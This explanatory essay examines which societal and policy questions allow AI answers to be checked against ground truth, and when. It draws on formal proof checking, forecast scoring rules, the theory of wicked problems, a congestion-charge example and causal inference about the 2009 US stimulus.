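# Societal questions on which AI answers cannot be checked, or can be checked only too late

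## What it takes to check an answer

An answer is checkable when someone can compare it with a fact that settles whether it is right. Answers to many questions about society can't be checked this way. Nobody can rerun the last ten years without a law to see what the law achieved, and no measurement can settle how much a government should spend to save a life. Other answers can be checked, but only long after the decision that depended on them. Human experts have always answered such questions anyway, often with a number. People and governments now also put them to AI language models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, and have to decide how far to believe the answers.

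For some AI answers, the check is close to perfect. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic (the company that makes Claude), released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, places all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, on one line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this limits, as tightly as possible, how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. Lean is a program in which mathematicians write arguments in a formal language so that a small core program, the kernel, can test whether each step follows from the ones before.

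Volunteers certified the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the intended theorem, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on university servers. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). None of these checks required anyone to understand the argument. As Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, they show that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof.

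Even here, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n of 3 or more) that looks right but is false. It allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann Hypothesis, experts had vetted the formal statement beforehand.

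Suppose a finance ministry asks the same model whether a carbon tax will leave people in 2100 better off. The model can produce a long, well-argued answer that may even be correct, but the ministry cannot check it the way a programmer can check code by compiling it.

### Ground truth and the kinds of check

An answer's ground truth is the fact one could use to mark it right or wrong. For the Riemann Hypothesis, it is whether the statement follows from the axioms of mathematics. For the carbon tax, it would be how the year 2100 with the tax compares with the year 2100 without it. Four kinds of check give access to ground truth, but some come much closer to it than others.

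Proof comes closest to a conclusive check, but it works only where someone can state the question formally. Software tests also give a pass or fail result, but they are weaker because they cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

Many claims about the future can be checked just by waiting. If a model gives a party a 70% chance of winning next month's election, the vote count will show whether the party won, and the forecast can then be scored. Forecasters call this point the resolution of the question.

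The best check on an answer about causes is an experiment that others can repeat, because observing what happened after a policy does not show what the policy did. Suppose a city has 2,000 applicants for 1,000 places on a job-training course and draws lots. The results for applicants who lose the draw show roughly how the winners would have fared without the course, and a second city can repeat the experiment to see whether the effect holds there. The experiment measures the course's average effect, not its effect on any one applicant.

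When none of this is possible, people treat expert judgment as the ground truth, but experts may disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had AI safety researchers rate research proposals and estimated how often another researcher would share a given preference. The estimate was 53% at first, barely better than chance. It rose to 68% after the researchers had discussed their disagreements in pairs and the team had kept only the judgments in which the raters were strongly confident. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale left 92 pairs and raised the estimate to 77%. This filtering is a sensible way to build a test, but it leaves out the cases on which experts disagree, and in public policy those are often the cases people most want settled.

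### Grading a probability

When a forecast gives a party a 70% chance of winning an election, the result does not prove the forecast right or wrong. Forecasters therefore grade probabilities with a formula. The choice of formula matters because, under a bad one, people can get a better score by misreporting what they believe.

A forecaster can benefit from claiming false certainty if the penalty is simply the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the same forecaster says 100%, the expected penalty falls to 0.30.

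A proper scoring rule is a formula without this defect: forecasters expect their best score by stating their true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Brier's solution was to square the gap:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and lower is better. A 70% forecast that comes true scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. One that does not come true scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. For a forecaster who believes 70%, the expected score from stating p is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is smallest at exactly p = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Saying 100% now costs 0.30. (Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2, and the version now common is half of it, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes, so it pays to ask which one a published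 score uses.)

The other standard rule, the log score, looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Because of the minus sign, lower scores are better here too. The 70% forecast scores −ln(0.7) ≈ 0.36 if the event happens and −ln(0.3) ≈ 1.20 if it does not. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong.

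| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The last row matters in practice. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared four sets of day-ahead forecasts of solar flares. By the Brier score, the Korean space weather agency (0.184) did slightly better than Trinity College Dublin (0.193). By the log score, the Korean agency came last, with an infinite average, because it had given zero probability to an outcome that then occurred. The economist Reinhard Selten thought so harsh a penalty unacceptable, but it may suit forecasts of catastrophes. Picking a rule means judging which errors matter, and Waghmare and Ziegel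 note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

A single score is also very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 95%. Seven times in ten the event happens and the overconfident forecaster gets the better score. The more accurate forecaster reliably comes out ahead only when scores are averaged over many such questions (0.21 against about 0.27 on the Brier score, where lower is better).

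A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts, and even ten are too few. If the events a forecaster rates at 70% actually happen only half the time, there is still about a 17% chance that seven or more out of ten will happen and the forecaster will look calibrated. Even when a calibrated forecaster makes a hundred forecasts at 70%, the share that come true will usually fall anywhere from 61% to 79%. These figures assume that the events are independent. A hundred forecasts that all depend on the same recession provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

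Calibration isn't enough either. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also has to tell the wet days from the dry ones, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call discrimination. The Brier and log scores reward both calibration and discrimination.

All of these calculations require y. Some tests work without it, such as checking whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, but they don't measure accuracy.

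### Four obstacles

The carbon tax shows what can keep y out of reach.

To know what the tax did, one would have to compare what happened in a country that adopted it with what would have happened there without it (the policy counterfactual). Nobody ever observes the counterfactual, so statisticians in 2100 could measure incomes and temperatures very precisely but would have only half of the comparison.

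The outcome also comes too late, because the ministry has to decide now and today's model will be obsolete by 2100. Some questions resolve sooner but only once, such as whether a particular country will break up this decade. Each of these yields a single score, which is weak evidence of a model's accuracy.

Whether the tax leaves people better off depends on values as well as facts. The tax costs people money now and spares other people damage later, and weighing the two requires a view on how much the later people count. According to an article from the Cato Institute, decades of debate have produced no definitive answer to that question. Two analysts who agree on every physical and economic forecast could therefore still disagree about the tax.

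Lastly, the answer may change the outcome. If the ministry publishes a forecast that voters will repeal the tax within five years, firms may put off the investments that would have made the tax work. The tax then achieves little, and voters repeal it. The forecast scores well partly because it helped cause the repeal.

Most hard policy questions involve more than one of these difficulties, and the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked."

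### Why this matters more for AI

Human advisers face the same obstacles, but AI differs partly in how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a high score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the method, explains that checkable tasks suit it well because nobody has to show the model the right steps if a program can check the result, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one. For tasks without such a check, developers usually train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions as the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the two methods as complements, with human feedback still necessary for subjective tasks. On the carbon tax, though, a preference score rewards the answer that people find convincing, and nobody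 can check whether that answer is also true.

Some of the skill a model learns on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that can't be checked. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each. Training on mathematics problems with an automatic check raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.8%, and its win rate in open-ended conversation from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on open-ended prompts with a preference score did almost as well in mathematics (79.2%) and reached 61.2% in conversation. More checkable material did not close the gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions reached only 30.3%. This evidence is indirect, because the models were tiny by current standards and another language model judged the conversations for quality, which is different from correctness on a question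 such as tax policy. Still, it counts against assuming that a model's views on other subjects are reliable because it does well in mathematics.

Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

Another problem is that human evaluators may soon know less than the systems they evaluate. This does no harm if the systems' answers can be checked well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop methods to reduce faults such as deception in other models. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers. Public benchmarks showed which methods worked, so nobody had to rely on the agents' own claims. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn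 that an automated researcher's errors can pass unnoticed where fallible human judgment is the only check.

Superior judgment can also go unnoticed. On the research proposals that Baig and colleagues used, the best model agreed with the experts' preferences 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. The model probably has worse judgment. But a model with better judgment than the experts would also lose marks wherever it disagreed with them, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

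## Sorting a question: wicked problems as a map

Most policy questions can be checked at least in part. We can test whether a carbon tax cuts fuel sales in its first year, even though we can't yet test whether it will leave people better off in 2100. A list of the ways checks fail helps separate the parts of a question that can be checked from those that can't. The best-known list comes from city planning. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) gives ten reasons why planners cannot solve social problems the way engineers solve technical ones. Critics have since refuted parts of the theory, but the rest is useful for judging answers.

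### What Rittel and Webber were attacking

American planners of the 1960s had some reason for confidence, since their professions had paved the streets, piped clean water into nearly every building and all but ended the most feared diseases. Yet the public was fighting them, in court and in street protests, over freeways and redevelopment schemes. Rittel and Webber, two professors at Berkeley, thought the professions had succeeded on problems that everybody defined in the same way, and had wrongly concluded that planning was a kind of applied science. The ideal planning system, on this view, would continuously search for goals, forecast, simulate the alternatives, monitor the results and correct its own errors. Rittel and Webber called such a system unattainable and doubted that it was even desirable.

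They called the problems that do suit this approach "tame". Examples are solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown compound and finding checkmate in five moves. A problem is tame if the solver knows what the task is and everyone can tell whether the solver has done it. Tame problems can still be extremely hard, and by this definition the Riemann Hypothesis is one of them.

Wicked problems have neither feature. Rittel and Webber put nearly all of public policy in this class, including adjusting a tax rate. They used "wicked" to mean tricky or malignant, without implying evil intent.

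### The ten properties

Rittel and Webber list the properties in sequence. The table keeps their numbering but groups the properties by what each one makes unavailable to someone who wants to check an answer.

| What the checker lacks | Properties of a wicked problem |
|---|---|
| Something fixed to mark the answer against | 1. It has no definitive formulation. 6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions. 8. It may be a symptom of another problem. |
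| A true-or-false verdict | 3. Its solutions are good or bad, not true or false. |
| A date on which the check is complete | 2. It has no stopping rule. 4. Its solutions have no immediate and no ultimate test. |
| A second try | 5. Every solution is a one-shot operation. 7. Every wicked problem is essentially unique. 10. The planner has no right to be wrong. |
| A settled cause | 9. Many explanations fit the same facts, and the choice of explanation determines the remedy. |

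"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" uses poverty as an example of a problem with no fixed formulation. If poverty means low income, the source may be a weak regional economy or a lack of skills. If it is a lack of skills, part of the problem lies in the schools, and someone has to say where. Poor health is another possible cause. Each diagnosis implies a remedy, so people cannot finish defining the problem before they look for solutions. Suppose one language model answers "How should we reduce poverty?" with a plan for wages and another with a plan for schools. Both may have their facts right, but no single marking scheme covers both answers, because they define the problem differently.

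The list of options is open too. A city that wants less street crime could disarm its police or repeal the laws that make marijuana use a crime. Rittel and Webber even mention giving free loot to would-be thieves. Repeal would lower recorded crime at once simply by changing the definition, so a careless evaluator would judge the policy a complete success. Because the list is open, checking every option in an AI answer will not reveal a better one that the model left out. No rule fixes the level at which to tackle the problem either (property 8). Street crime may be a symptom of moral decay or of too little opportunity, while a police chief will probably say that the police need better hardware.

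Property 3 concerns values. Qualified chemists can check a structural formula independently and will normally agree, but the many people entitled to judge a freeway do so by their own interests and beliefs, and nobody has the authority to set the criteria for everyone else.

Even people who share the same values can judge a plan too early. A freeway has consequences for decades, and the late ones may outweigh the early ones, so a plan that looks good after five years may still prove to be a mistake. Rittel and Webber argue that a full appraisal would have to wait until the consequences had run out. Planners also have no equivalent of checkmate to show that their analysis is complete, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. An AI's analysis can be incomplete too, and a model's list of six effects of a policy is no evidence that there are only six.

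Trial and error doesn't help much if each trial does lasting damage. Nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then easily put it right, and pupils carry the effects of an experimental curriculum into adult life. Copying another city is risky because one difference may matter more than all the similarities. A city planning a subway may resemble San Francisco in layout but have commuters with quite different habits. Property 10 is about blame. Planners are held responsible for the harm their failures do, so they can't learn from failure as freely as scientists can, whose colleagues don't blame them for proposing hypotheses that later fail.

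The last obstacle is establishing cause, which Rittel and Webber illustrate by returning to street crime. Suppose a city blames crime on a shortage of police and hires more officers. Over the next few years arrests rise, and so do offences, though slightly more slowly than the economy grows. The policy's defenders can say that crime would have risen even more without the new officers, that an unusual influx of criminals spoiled the result, or that it is too early to tell. Rittel and Webber conclude that no crucial test is possible and that people choose the explanation that fits their intentions. The first defence is a claim about the policy counterfactual, and it may well be true, but nobody can confirm or refute it from one city's crime figures.

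None of the ten properties covers forecasts that change their own outcomes, so anyone using the list to sort questions has to add this obstacle.

### How well the theory holds up

"Wicked problem" has become a very popular term. In *De lömska lömska problemen* (The Wicked, Wicked Problems), the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos (2025) count more than 90,000 articles that use it, but they think it is no more than a dramatic label.

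Their most damaging charge is that the theory leaves out what social scientists can do. Rittel and Webber wrote that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was "bound to fail". Economists have since tested many policies in field experiments, and Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee received the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for using such experiments to study how to reduce poverty, which was Rittel and Webber's own leading example. A field experiment can show whether a particular programme raised people's incomes, though it does not settle what poverty is.

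Arrhenius and Roussos also go through the properties one at a time. A city can correct a badly built freeway. Every freeway is unique, but so is every person, and medicine still works because people are alike enough. Criminologists studying street crime can ask which combination of factors has the best evidence, without having to find a single cause. Natural scientists also make excuses for failed predictions, so planners are not unusual in doing so. If endless consequences make a solution untestable, they make every action untestable, so property 4 cannot distinguish a special class of problems.

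These replies seriously weaken properties 5, 7 and 9, but do much less against properties 3 and 4. Arrhenius and Roussos accept that many social problems involve disagreement about values, and that a trial's results are hard to carry over to a new population. Showing that all actions have endless consequences makes the difficulty more general but does not supply the missing test.

Stockholm's congestion charge is a counterexample to Rittel and Webber's claim that every solution is a one-shot operation. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) describes how the city introduced a charge for driving in 2006 as a seven-month trial and then held a referendum. A majority voted in favour, and the charge came back in August 2007. A toll is much easier to remove than a freeway, so whether a solution can be reversed depends on the policy.

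The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. The ten properties fit every social problem if read loosely and almost none if read strictly. C. West Churchman, who heard an early presentation of the idea, wrote in 1967 that the only problems that weren't wicked seemed to belong to places of play, such as the nursery and the university. The political scientist B. Guy Peters, whose view Arrhenius and Roussos report, requires a wicked problem to have every property and concludes that governments face relatively few of them. For *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, Peters and Tarpey (2019) surveyed policy experts, who saw few if any problems with all the attributes. The survey measures only what experts perceive, but Peters and Tarpey sensibly conclude that the full list is a poor way to classify problems, though the presence or absence of a single attribute can help people understand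 one.

Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, go further and reject the concept. In their view, a problem is hard to settle because the people inquiring into it have very different ideas and interests and insist on maintaining those differences. Practitioners make progress by breaking the problem into sub-questions and accepting partial answers. Hoppe and Turnbull, in *The politicality of problem structuring*, sort problems on two scales: how certain the participants' knowledge is and how far they agree on norms. The same problem can move along both scales as events and political power shift, so wickedness is not a fixed property of a problem.

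Hoppe and Turnbull's scales describe the politics of a problem well, but they are a poor guide to whether an answer can be checked. A group can be certain and united and still be wrong. For example, a city council may unanimously trust a traffic forecast that next year's counts will refute, and that problem would look fully structured on these scales.

The main defence of the concept is that wickedness comes in degrees. *Forty years of wicked problems literature* (Head, 2019) proposes a continuum in place of the two categories. *Wicked and less wicked problems* (Alford and Head) objects to "totalising" accounts, which treat a complex problem as one intractable mass. The continuum also includes problems that look technical. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (Newman and Head, 2017) examines the debates over climate change, genetically modified foods and hydraulic fracturing, where scientific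 knowledge is central, and argues that more information alone is unlikely to resolve such problems.

Treating wickedness as a matter of degree avoids having to call every problem wicked or none. But a single scale doesn't show why an answer is hard to check. Two problems may both be moderately wicked, one because its results take thirty years to appear and the other because people disagree about fairness. Waiting will help with only the first. For someone checking an answer, the kind of obstacle matters more than the degree of wickedness, and different parts of one question can face different kinds.

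### Whether AI can resolve wicked problems

The planning system that Rittel and Webber dismissed in 1973 would then have needed an enormous staff. Levine (2026), in *Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?*, points out that many people now imagine AI working like that system. Levine traces the wickedness of problems to three sources: the difficulty of knowing enough, the need for moral choices, and disagreement over who has the right to decide. A large model might help with the first, perhaps by taking in far more about a school system and its surroundings than any researcher could.

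Levine asked two chatbots whether AI can resolve wicked problems. ChatGPT answered that it cannot, because AI cannot legitimately choose whose values count. Claude stressed that the people involved can't agree on what the problem is. Levine does not treat these answers as evidence of a real limit. This seems right, since developers decide how their models respond to such requests and could decide differently.

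Levine thinks AI resembles a social institution. A market, for example, turns a vast number of human decisions into prices. Integrated assessment models, which economists and climate scientists use to estimate the costs and benefits of cutting carbon emissions, combine thousands of findings, and no one understands more than a tiny part of one. Institutions like these already deal with complexity and conflicts of value, so AI will be able to produce answers to wicked problems too. Levine fears that people will accept those answers because they are quick and cheap, and because nobody can show that their own are better.

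This fear is reasonable because the answers can't be checked. When an outcome can show that an answer is bad, the answer loses its appeal, however little it cost. Without such an outcome, speed and price are among the few things left to compare. More knowledge doesn't solve this, because a minister would still have trouble telling a better answer from a worse one. The practical response is to find out how much of the answer can be tested against outcomes.

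### A sorting procedure

The useful remainder of the theory fits into three steps.

1. Split the question until each part makes a single claim. A part is small enough when someone can say what would count against it.
2. Name the obstacle to checking each part. It may be a missing counterfactual, a long wait, a case that happens only once, a value judgment, or an answer that changes the outcome. Some parts will face no obstacle, and others several.
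3. Write down the earliest date on which anyone could check the part, and what the check would show.

The third step should come before the policy starts, because some checks need measurements taken before then. It also exposes supposed checks that would show something other than the answer's claim.

Suppose a city council asks a language model, "Should our city introduce a congestion charge?" The model says yes and gives its reasons. If the charge would start on 1 January 2028, the council might sort the answer like this:

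| Part of the answer | Main obstacle | Earliest check | What the check would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic in the zone will be 10% lower in the first year | None, if the charge goes ahead | January 2029, with early signs in spring 2028 | Whether traffic fell, but not why |
| The charge will have caused the fall | Missing counterfactual | Early 2029, if the city picks comparison areas and starts measuring before 2028 | An estimate that depends on the comparison |
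| Residents will be healthier in 30 years | Long wait and missing counterfactual | 2058 for health, 2029 for air quality | Trends in health, with the charge's share probably too small to see |
| The charge is fair | Value judgment | No date for fairness, 2029 for who pays | Who gains and who loses, but not whether that is acceptable |
| Drivers will not respond to the published forecast | The answer may change the outcome | First weeks of 2028 | Total traffic, but not how much of it the forecast caused |

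Cities with a congestion charge already provide evidence on most of these rows. The traffic forecast is the easy one to check. *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006* (Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues) found that congestion fell by more than planners had anticipated, so a seven-month trial was enough to show that the forecast had been too cautious. The city needed several more years to learn whether the effect would last. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) then reported that the reduction in traffic had grown slightly, after allowing for outside influences.

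Establishing cause is harder. Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged cars $9 at peak hours to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York City Congestion Fee Cuts Pollution by 22% in Toll Area* (2025). *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) estimates the toll's effect on traffic speeds by comparing New York with a blend of other cities. In an early version, quoted by the Public Policy Institute (2025), speeds in the zone rose by 16% in the first two months. In the revised version, the rise is 11%. Both figures may be right for their own periods, but a council that checked only once, after two months, would have recorded 16%.

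Researchers disagree much more about the toll's effect on air quality. A Cornell University study, as Smart Cities Dive reported, found that daily peaks of fine particles in the zone were 22% lower in the first six months than projected without the toll. Cook and colleagues found little effect. The New York City Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) also found no significant difference due to the toll, using a full year of data and a comparison site on an expressway where the toll was not expected to change traffic.

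The smaller effect seems more likely. Vehicles produce only about 14% of the city's fine-particle emissions, so a 10% cut in traffic would remove about 1.4% of them. A 22% fall from the toll alone would be surprising, since even a ban on all vehicles would remove only 14%. The Cornell figure could still be right, because it concerns daily peaks in one part of the city, where traffic may have a larger share. All three teams estimated what would have happened without the toll, and they still reached different results.

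For health, the difficulty of detecting any effect is a bigger problem than the wait until the date in the table. *ZIP Code-Level Estimation of Air Quality and Health Risk*, a modelling study done before New York's toll began, estimated that a 15% cut in traffic in the zone would mean six fewer deaths and three fewer emergency visits for asthma a year in midtown Manhattan. In a hypothetical district with 3,000 deaths a year, chance alone typically moves the total by about 55 in either direction, which would hide a drop of six. Thirty years of records would contain about 90,000 deaths, with a typical chance variation of 300, while the charge would have prevented 180, so the council could still not know in 2058 whether it had reduced deaths. It would do better to measure the air in 2029 and ask how well other research supports the claim that cleaner air leads to fewer deaths.

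Much of the fairness question can be measured. A driver who pays $9 a day, five days a week, for 48 weeks a year spends $2,160, which is about 7% of an income of $30,000 and 1% of an income of $200,000. The council can also find out how many drivers are in each position and who benefits from faster buses. But it can't measure whether the burden is acceptable, and opinions on that may shift once people have lived with the charge. Eliasson describes fierce hostility to the Stockholm charge at first and support from more than two-thirds of the population later. Such figures show that most people accept a policy, but they don't show that it is fair to the minority who lose by it.

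Drivers' reactions could make even the forecast in the easy row wrong. If the council announces that the roads will be clear, some drivers may decide that a clear road is worth $9, and the roads will be less clear than forecast.

Governments like to cut a messy problem into small technical projects, and Head argues that doing so does not tame it. This is a fair objection to sorting if the council treats the five sorted rows as a decision. The rows also interact. Revenue from the charge could pay for better public transport, which would affect traffic, health and fairness, and the New York health model left that benefit out. So the council should add a row for effects that span several others, and should expect it to be hard to check. Sorting helps the council see which claims it can test, but the council still has to weigh the claims against one another.

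### Two ways to misuse the map

The bottom half of the table is hard to check, but that is no reason to give up on the whole of it. Concluding that any answer about congestion charges is a matter of opinion, because nobody can prove that a charge is fair, is the "totalising" that Alford and Head complain of. People who reason this way won't compare the model's traffic forecast with the traffic counts, although the comparison is easy and could matter a great deal. Traffic effects were pivotal in Stockholm, where Eliasson and colleagues credit the change in public attitudes before the referendum to improvements in travel time that were large enough for people to notice. If the city had treated the whole question as a clash of values, voters would have had only their first opinions to go on.

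The opposite mistake is to check the easy parts and trust the rest. In *ICYMI* (2026), a press release for the first anniversary of New York's toll, the transit authority (MTA) announced that traffic was down 11% and pollution in the zone was down 22%. The traffic figure rests largely on counting vehicles, but the pollution figure depends on an estimate of what the air would have been like without the toll. Seven months later, the city's Health Department found no significant effect on pollution. A reader who had confirmed the traffic figure and therefore believed the pollution figure would have gone wrong on the one that needed more care.

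AI answers make this mistake easy because they present all the parts together in the same confident tone. If the model's traffic forecast comes true, that is some evidence for claims that rest on the same traffic model, such as next year's toll revenue. It is very weak evidence about health in 2058 and no evidence about fairness. A failed forecast can be more informative. The health model for New York was based on a 15% fall in traffic, but the actual fall was closer to 11%. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, the estimate drops from six deaths prevented each year to about four. The council can make that correction in 2029, even though death records will never confirm either number.

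## Judging claims about what a past policy did

A language model's answer that a law saved jobs or cut poverty depends on a guess about what would have happened if the law had never passed (the policy counterfactual). To judge the answer, we have to find that guess and see how well the evidence supports it.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians set the problem out with two numbers for each case. Y(1) is the outcome for a person, city or country with the policy, and Y(0) is the outcome for the same person, city or country without it. They call these the potential outcomes, and the effect of the policy is the difference:

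effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

Only one of the two ever happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. If a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic course, we can test the child at the end, but we will never learn what the same child would have scored after the standard course. (For a policy nobody has tried, both numbers are missing. And when people heed a warning, the missing number is the harm they may have prevented.)

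A light switch seems to escape the problem. We flick it, the light comes on, and we credit the switch because we assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. If the light had been flickering by itself all evening, we would be much less sure. This is one of Holland's two ways round the problem: assume that the case would have stayed as it was. The other is to give up on single cases and estimate an average:

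average effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

A lottery for training places works because the two averages can come from different people. Holland stresses that both approaches depend on assumptions nobody can test. Comparing averages also requires many cases, and a national policy often provides only one.

### The 2009 stimulus

In January 2009, shortly before Barack Obama became president, his advisers Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein published a chart with two lines. One forecast US unemployment with a recovery plan and the other without it. For the end of 2010, the lines stood at about 7.0% and 8.8%. Congress passed the plan in February, with $787 billion of tax cuts and spending, or roughly 5% of GDP, according to Romer (2009), in *So, Is It Working?*

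Unemployment then rose above both lines and was 10% in December 2009. A Senate Finance Committee (2010) chart from the following September put it at 9.6%. Opponents thought this settled the matter, and *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010) used the 10% figure to argue that the law had failed to deliver the promised jobs. Supporters disagreed, and the economist Josh Bivens told Congress that the law had worked roughly as advertised and had kept unemployment from nearing 12% (Bivens, 2012). *The Economic Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (2014), by the White House's own Council of Economic Advisers, later credited the law with about 6 million job-years, where a job-year is one full-time job for one year.

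Both sides had the same unemployment figures, so they agreed about Y(1) but disagreed about Y(0). If unemployment without the plan would have been 8.8%, as the chart forecast, an actual rate of 9.6% means the plan raised unemployment by 0.8 points, which is a much stronger claim than saying it fell short. If the rate would otherwise have been close to 12%, the plan lowered it by about two points.

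The figures do show that the forecast of 7.0% was wrong. But that forecast combined a guess about the recession with a guess about the plan, and one unemployment rate can't show which guess was wrong. It seems likelier that the forecast underestimated the recession than that the stimulus destroyed jobs, but that doesn't establish that the plan cut unemployment by the 1.8 points its designers expected.

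Before the stimulus law passed, the Joint Economic Committee's *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* (2009) warned that the forecast offered "no useful standard" for measuring results. The criticism was fair, because nobody can count the jobs a law "saved" without knowing how many would have been lost without it. The record of a later U.S. congressional hearing contains both a chart titled "Forecast vs. Reality" and the White House economists' report on the law's impact.

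### Substitutes for the missing outcome

The table lists four ways to estimate Y(0), from strongest to weakest, although a badly run trial can be worse than a good natural experiment.

| Method | Where Y(0) comes from | What one can check | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People who lost a lottery | Whether the groups were alike beforehand, and whether people dropped out | Whether the result holds elsewhere or on a national scale |
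| Natural experiment | Similar people or places that an accident or rule left out | Whether both groups followed the same trend before the policy | Whether they would have gone on doing so |
| Synthetic control | A weighted blend of places without the policy | Whether the blend matched the real place for years beforehand | Whether anything else hit the real place at the same time |
| Structural model | Equations that describe how the economy works | Whether the equations reproduce past data | Whether they still hold under the policy |

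A national stimulus could not be randomly assigned, but some states received more money than others for reasons unrelated to their economies, and economists can compare these states as a natural experiment. Money spent in Ohio may create jobs in Michigan, so the comparison shows only how much better the states that received more money did than the others. The national effect could be larger or smaller.

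Researchers use synthetic control when a single place adopts a policy and no other place resembles it closely enough to serve as a comparison. Suppose a state with 6.0% unemployment introduces a hiring subsidy. A blend of 60% state A (5.0%) and 40% state B (7.5%) also gives 6.0%, and has tracked the state's rate for the previous ten years. Two years later, A is at 6.0% and B is at 8.5%, so the blend is at 7.0%. If the state with the subsidy is at 6.2%, the estimated effect is −0.8 points. The researcher then repeats the exercise for states that had no subsidy. If gaps of 0.8 points appear there too, the subsidy probably isn't the explanation. Researchers used this method to estimate that New York's toll raised traffic speeds by 11%.

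To forecast how many jobs the stimulus would create, Romer and Bernstein multiplied each type of spending by a multiplier, the amount each dollar was expected to add to GDP. They then assumed that 1% more GDP meant about a million more jobs, so a 3.7% rise in GDP became 3,675,000 jobs. The Joint Economic Committee objected that the multipliers came from periods very unlike 2009. A later evaluation that applies the same multipliers to the money actually spent will look like a finding about what the plan did, but its result would be the same whatever had happened to unemployment.

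For some policies all four methods are weak. GSSR's *From Laboratories to Language Models* gives the example of American export controls on chips. If China catches up in chipmaking within five years, it may be hard to tell how far the controls sped this up, because no one can observe a China that never faced them. The article also notes that experiments have an often overlooked advantage, because outsiders can check whether a researcher followed a clearly specified procedure much more easily than they can judge a debate between experts.

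### LaLonde's test

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde found a way to measure how inaccurate the weaker methods are. Imbens and Xu (2024) review and update his study in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*.

LaLonde began with a randomised trial of the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, including women on welfare and men with criminal records. The trial showed that the programme raised 1978 earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys, as an economist without a trial would have had to. With the standard methods of the time, many of his estimates were large and negative, wrongly suggesting that the programme had lowered earnings. The estimates also varied widely, and statistical tests of fit gave little help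 in choosing between them.

The comparison groups explain much of this. Men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000.

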